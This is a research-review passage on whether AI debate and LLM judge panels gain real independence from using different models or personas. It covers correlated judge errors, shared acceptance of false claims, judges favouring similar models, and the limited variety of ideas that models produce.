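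The panel's majority was correct on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if they had erred independently. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Using models from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The correlation averaged 0.39 for models from different companies, compared with about 0.44 for two models from the same company. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average from 0.39 to 0.46, which is discouraging for debate because judges often reason at length before giving a verdict.

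Some of these errors may be shared viewpoints. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that had divided people, and a model that sided with a large minority counted as wrong. But ambiguity does not explain all of these errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

### False claims that every judge accepts

A correlation averages over many questions, but a dishonest debater needs only one falsehood that the whole panel believes. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often a whole panel believes a falsehood. Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in each of a set of true statements from a fact-checking dataset. Three small models, made by Meta, Alibaba and Google, then judged whether the altered statements were true.

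The table shows how often all three accepted a false statement, and how often they would have if their errors were independent. These percentages cover only statements that a stronger model, GPT-4o, recognised as false.

| What was changed | Correlation of errors | All three accepted it (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.40 | 15.9 | 5.1 |
| A name | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

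Larger models also agreed on false claims. On 190 false scientific claims from another dataset, the three small models unanimously accepted 10, and three larger models from the same families unanimously accepted 21.

Evidence helped much more. When Zhou and Lin gave the small models a trusted reference text with each claim, no false claim in the table's two groups or among the 190 scientific claims received all three votes. The models made far fewer errors on the scientific claims, though their errors still overlapped.

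In a debate, an honest debater could supply that evidence by quoting a reliable source, so the organisers might not need a different judge. But this is a best case, because the altered statements were short and the references directly contradicted them. A quotation would probably help less when judges agree on what the sugar trials found but share a mistaken view of how much trials can show.

### Mixed panels and copies that talk

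*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested panels of different models and groups of copies of one model. The study measured consistency instead of accuracy. Each judge compared two answers to a question twice, with their order reversed the second time. A consistent judge would prefer the same answer both times.

The mixed panels combined the verdicts of three models. The copies discussed the answers first, each in an assigned role such as critic, psychologist or scientist. Feng and colleagues call this a debate, but it is closer to deliberation, like the discussions that Wynn and colleagues studied. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the verdict was inconsistent. For the mixed panels, "one judge" means the panel's most consistent member. The easy comparisons were between answers of clearly different quality, and the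 hard ones between similar answers.

| Judges | Easy, one judge | Easy, group | Hard, one judge | Hard, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stronger models | 7.2 | 6.7 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| Three weaker models | 13.3 | 11.6 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| Copies of Qwen3-4B | 12.9 | 33.4 | 38.6 | 65.1 |
| Copies of Qwen3-30B | 18.0 | 26.1 | 64.9 | 51.8 |

The mixed panels were slightly more consistent than their best members, while discussion among copies of one model usually made judging much less consistent. The one exception, Qwen3-30B on hard comparisons, may be an artefact. In the main part of the study, the same model judging alone was inconsistent in only 41.3% of hard comparisons, a lower rate than it had after discussion.

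The results cannot establish that mixing models caused the improvement, because the two groups also followed different procedures. The mixed panels pooled their verdicts without talking, while the copies of one model talked to each other. A fairer test would have the copies vote without talking, or let the different models talk. Consistency is also a limited goal, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

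### Judges that favour models like themselves

If both debaters are copies of one model, a judge has no reason to prefer one debater's way of thinking to the other's. Using two different models may give the judge such a reason, and there is some evidence that this could matter.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models are. Counting how often the models give the same answer is misleading, because two good models will agree whenever both are right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement they would expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

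similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers are unrelated, both will be right 64% of the time and they will choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a near tie.

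Goel and colleagues then had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

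A judge without an answer key probably relies on its own idea of the answer, so a model that shares the judge's mistake will seem right. The same could happen in a debate when one debater's case fits the judge's mistaken beliefs. Goel and colleagues did not test debates, and the correlation they found does not prove that similarity caused the higher marks. But an organiser who pairs different models as debaters could guard against this by having each model argue both sides, or by using judges unlike either debater.

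Finding judges that make different mistakes may be getting harder. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The cause is unclear, although the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continued after early 2025, today's strongest models may be less useful together than their separate scores suggest.

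### Whether a persona supplies a viewpoint

An organiser could instead use one model and give each copy a different persona. An AI judge without a persona may not be neutral. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues asked five models about questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models gave fairly balanced answers when asked directly, but were much more likely to take a side when judging other answers or a debate. Debate judges also tended to keep the position they started with, whoever was debating. Copies of such a judge could easily agree on a question that divides people.

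A persona helps only if it changes what the judge finds convincing. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models as jurors in 500 invented US criminal cases. Each model played 12 jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. One juror was a 28-year-old law firm assistant in Chicago who had attended Black Lives Matter protests. The jurors saw the evidence, sometimes with a statement from the defendant, and chose either "not guilty" or a charge from a list. A human expert had rated the severity of each charge from 0 to 15.

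The personas clearly affected the substance of the verdicts, not just the wording. Conservative jurors chose the most severe charges and liberal jurors the least severe, with neutral jurors in between. With most models, a statement also helped a defendant more if the defendant's background was likely to appeal to someone with the juror's politics.

But Wu's profiles specified much of how the models should behave. Each included a numerical rating of the juror's politics, and the law firm assistant's profile described her as likely to emphasise defendants' rights. A model that sides with defendants may only be following its description. Some of the jurors' reasons also added little. One wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant", which repeats the persona without making a point about the evidence.

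Using several models added some variety that the personas did not. Both models played jurors with the same 12 profiles, but the statements lowered the average severity by 0.55 points with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and raised it by 0.59 points with Alibaba's Qwen3.

Wu compares the results mainly with published research on human jurors, in which conservatives are also more likely to convict. Reproducing a tendency like this is easier than predicting what a particular person will think. When Rahman and colleagues gave an AI judge the personas of real participants, its verdicts matched the participants' no better than before.

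A persona also cannot supply an argument that neither the model nor the persona's description contains, though it can change which of its own arguments the model uses. For example, a model told to be a parent who has run a dozen birthday parties may bring up parties sooner, but it won't have a real parent's memory of the children going wild before anyone had cut the cake.

### How many ideas models produce

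The same question applies to debaters. If every model tends to produce the same few arguments, using different models will add few new ones.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, much as Harrasse and colleagues did with judges' explanations. Answers from the same model were very similar, with an average above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share sources of training data or train on text written by other models.

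These scores do not measure how many ideas the models had. Two arguments about sugar might get a high score because both mention children, cake and parties, even though one is about excitement and the other is about what parents expect to see.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, tests this objection. Two answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases, even when they expressed different ideas. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request. But answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness may be real.

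Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly by collecting 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and having another AI model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were 37 different comparisons in all, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier.

To summarise a list like this, they calculated an effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

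Here, p is each idea's share of all the comparisons. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3, and the number falls towards 1 as one idea accounts for more of the comparisons. The effective number for all 750 answers was 6.2.

Much of that variety came from 132 answers that contained several metaphors to choose from. Five of the models wrote most of these answers, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in these answers. Among the answers with a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9, and 85.1% used a river.

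A debater with 100 words is in a similar position to a model that must choose one metaphor. The debater may know a dozen arguments and still open with the one that nearly every other model would choose. Organisers could ask debaters to list as many arguments as they can before choosing which to use, and give judges the full list. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made answers more varied, at least by the similarity measure.

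A metaphor isn't an argument, though, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Unlike a model choosing a metaphor, a debater has an opponent, who may attack the most popular argument and force the debater to find another.

### Two copies in the same debate

Copies of one model may overlook the same things even when they argue opposite sides. If the debater arguing that sugar causes hyperactivity relies on a badly designed trial, its opponent has to notice the flaw. An opponent with the same blind spot won't challenge the trial.

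Suppose a model misses 30% of such flaws. If its opponent is a copy that misses the same ones, 30% go unmentioned. If its opponent is a different model that also misses 30%, but independently, only 9% go unmentioned (0.3 × 0.3). Real models are probably somewhere in between. If their misses had a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found for judges' errors, about 17% would go unmentioned (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.7).

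These figures may overstate the benefit of using another model. Two copies won't miss exactly the same flaws, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next and the opponent has a reason to look for mistakes. The correlation could also be higher or lower for arguments than for judges' errors.

Training a debater against a copy of itself could make shared blind spots last longer, because the debater isn't penalized for missing an objection that the copy also misses. A different opponent might win by raising that objection, giving the debater a reason to prepare for it.

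In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy proposals, sometimes against another model and sometimes against a copy of themselves. After each of their three speeches, the debaters privately stated how likely they were to win. Their average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3% against other models and from 64.1% to 75.2% against copies.

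Both sides cannot be that likely to win, so many debaters must have underestimated the objections they heard, even when a different model raised them. A debater that thinks it is winning may see little need for a new argument. Prasad and Nguyen measured confidence and did not compare which arguments came up. Their transcripts could be used for that comparison, because both kinds of debate covered the same six proposals.

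### Compared with people

An AI model is trained on far more text than any person has read, so it may well be able to produce more arguments than any single human advocate. A group of people could still cover more arguments than the model if each person knows different ones.

Suppose there are 12 relevant arguments about sugar. A model can produce nine of them, and each person can produce four. Ten copies of the model can still produce only the same nine. If each person's four are random, three people can produce an average of 8.4 different arguments between them (12 × (1 − (⅔)³)), and five people can produce 10.4. Friends who read the same newspapers would produce fewer, because their arguments would overlap more.

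Kohli's figures somewhat support the idea that people differ more than models do. By the same formula, groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, while the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 on the same questions. But the comparison probably overstates how much people differ. For each question, the calculation drew ten answers from the pooled responses of 100 people instead of following the same ten people throughout. If some of those people consistently made the same mistakes, pooling would have hidden it. A group of ten parents who all trust what they saw at parties could be worth far fewer than four votes.

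The hivemind dispute still lacks a comparison with people's ideas. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues asked a matched group of people for metaphors about time, and most people might have chosen a river too. People are perhaps most likely to add something when an argument comes from experience that few have written about. A school cook who has watched the same children eat lunch every day might know something about sugar that no model has read.
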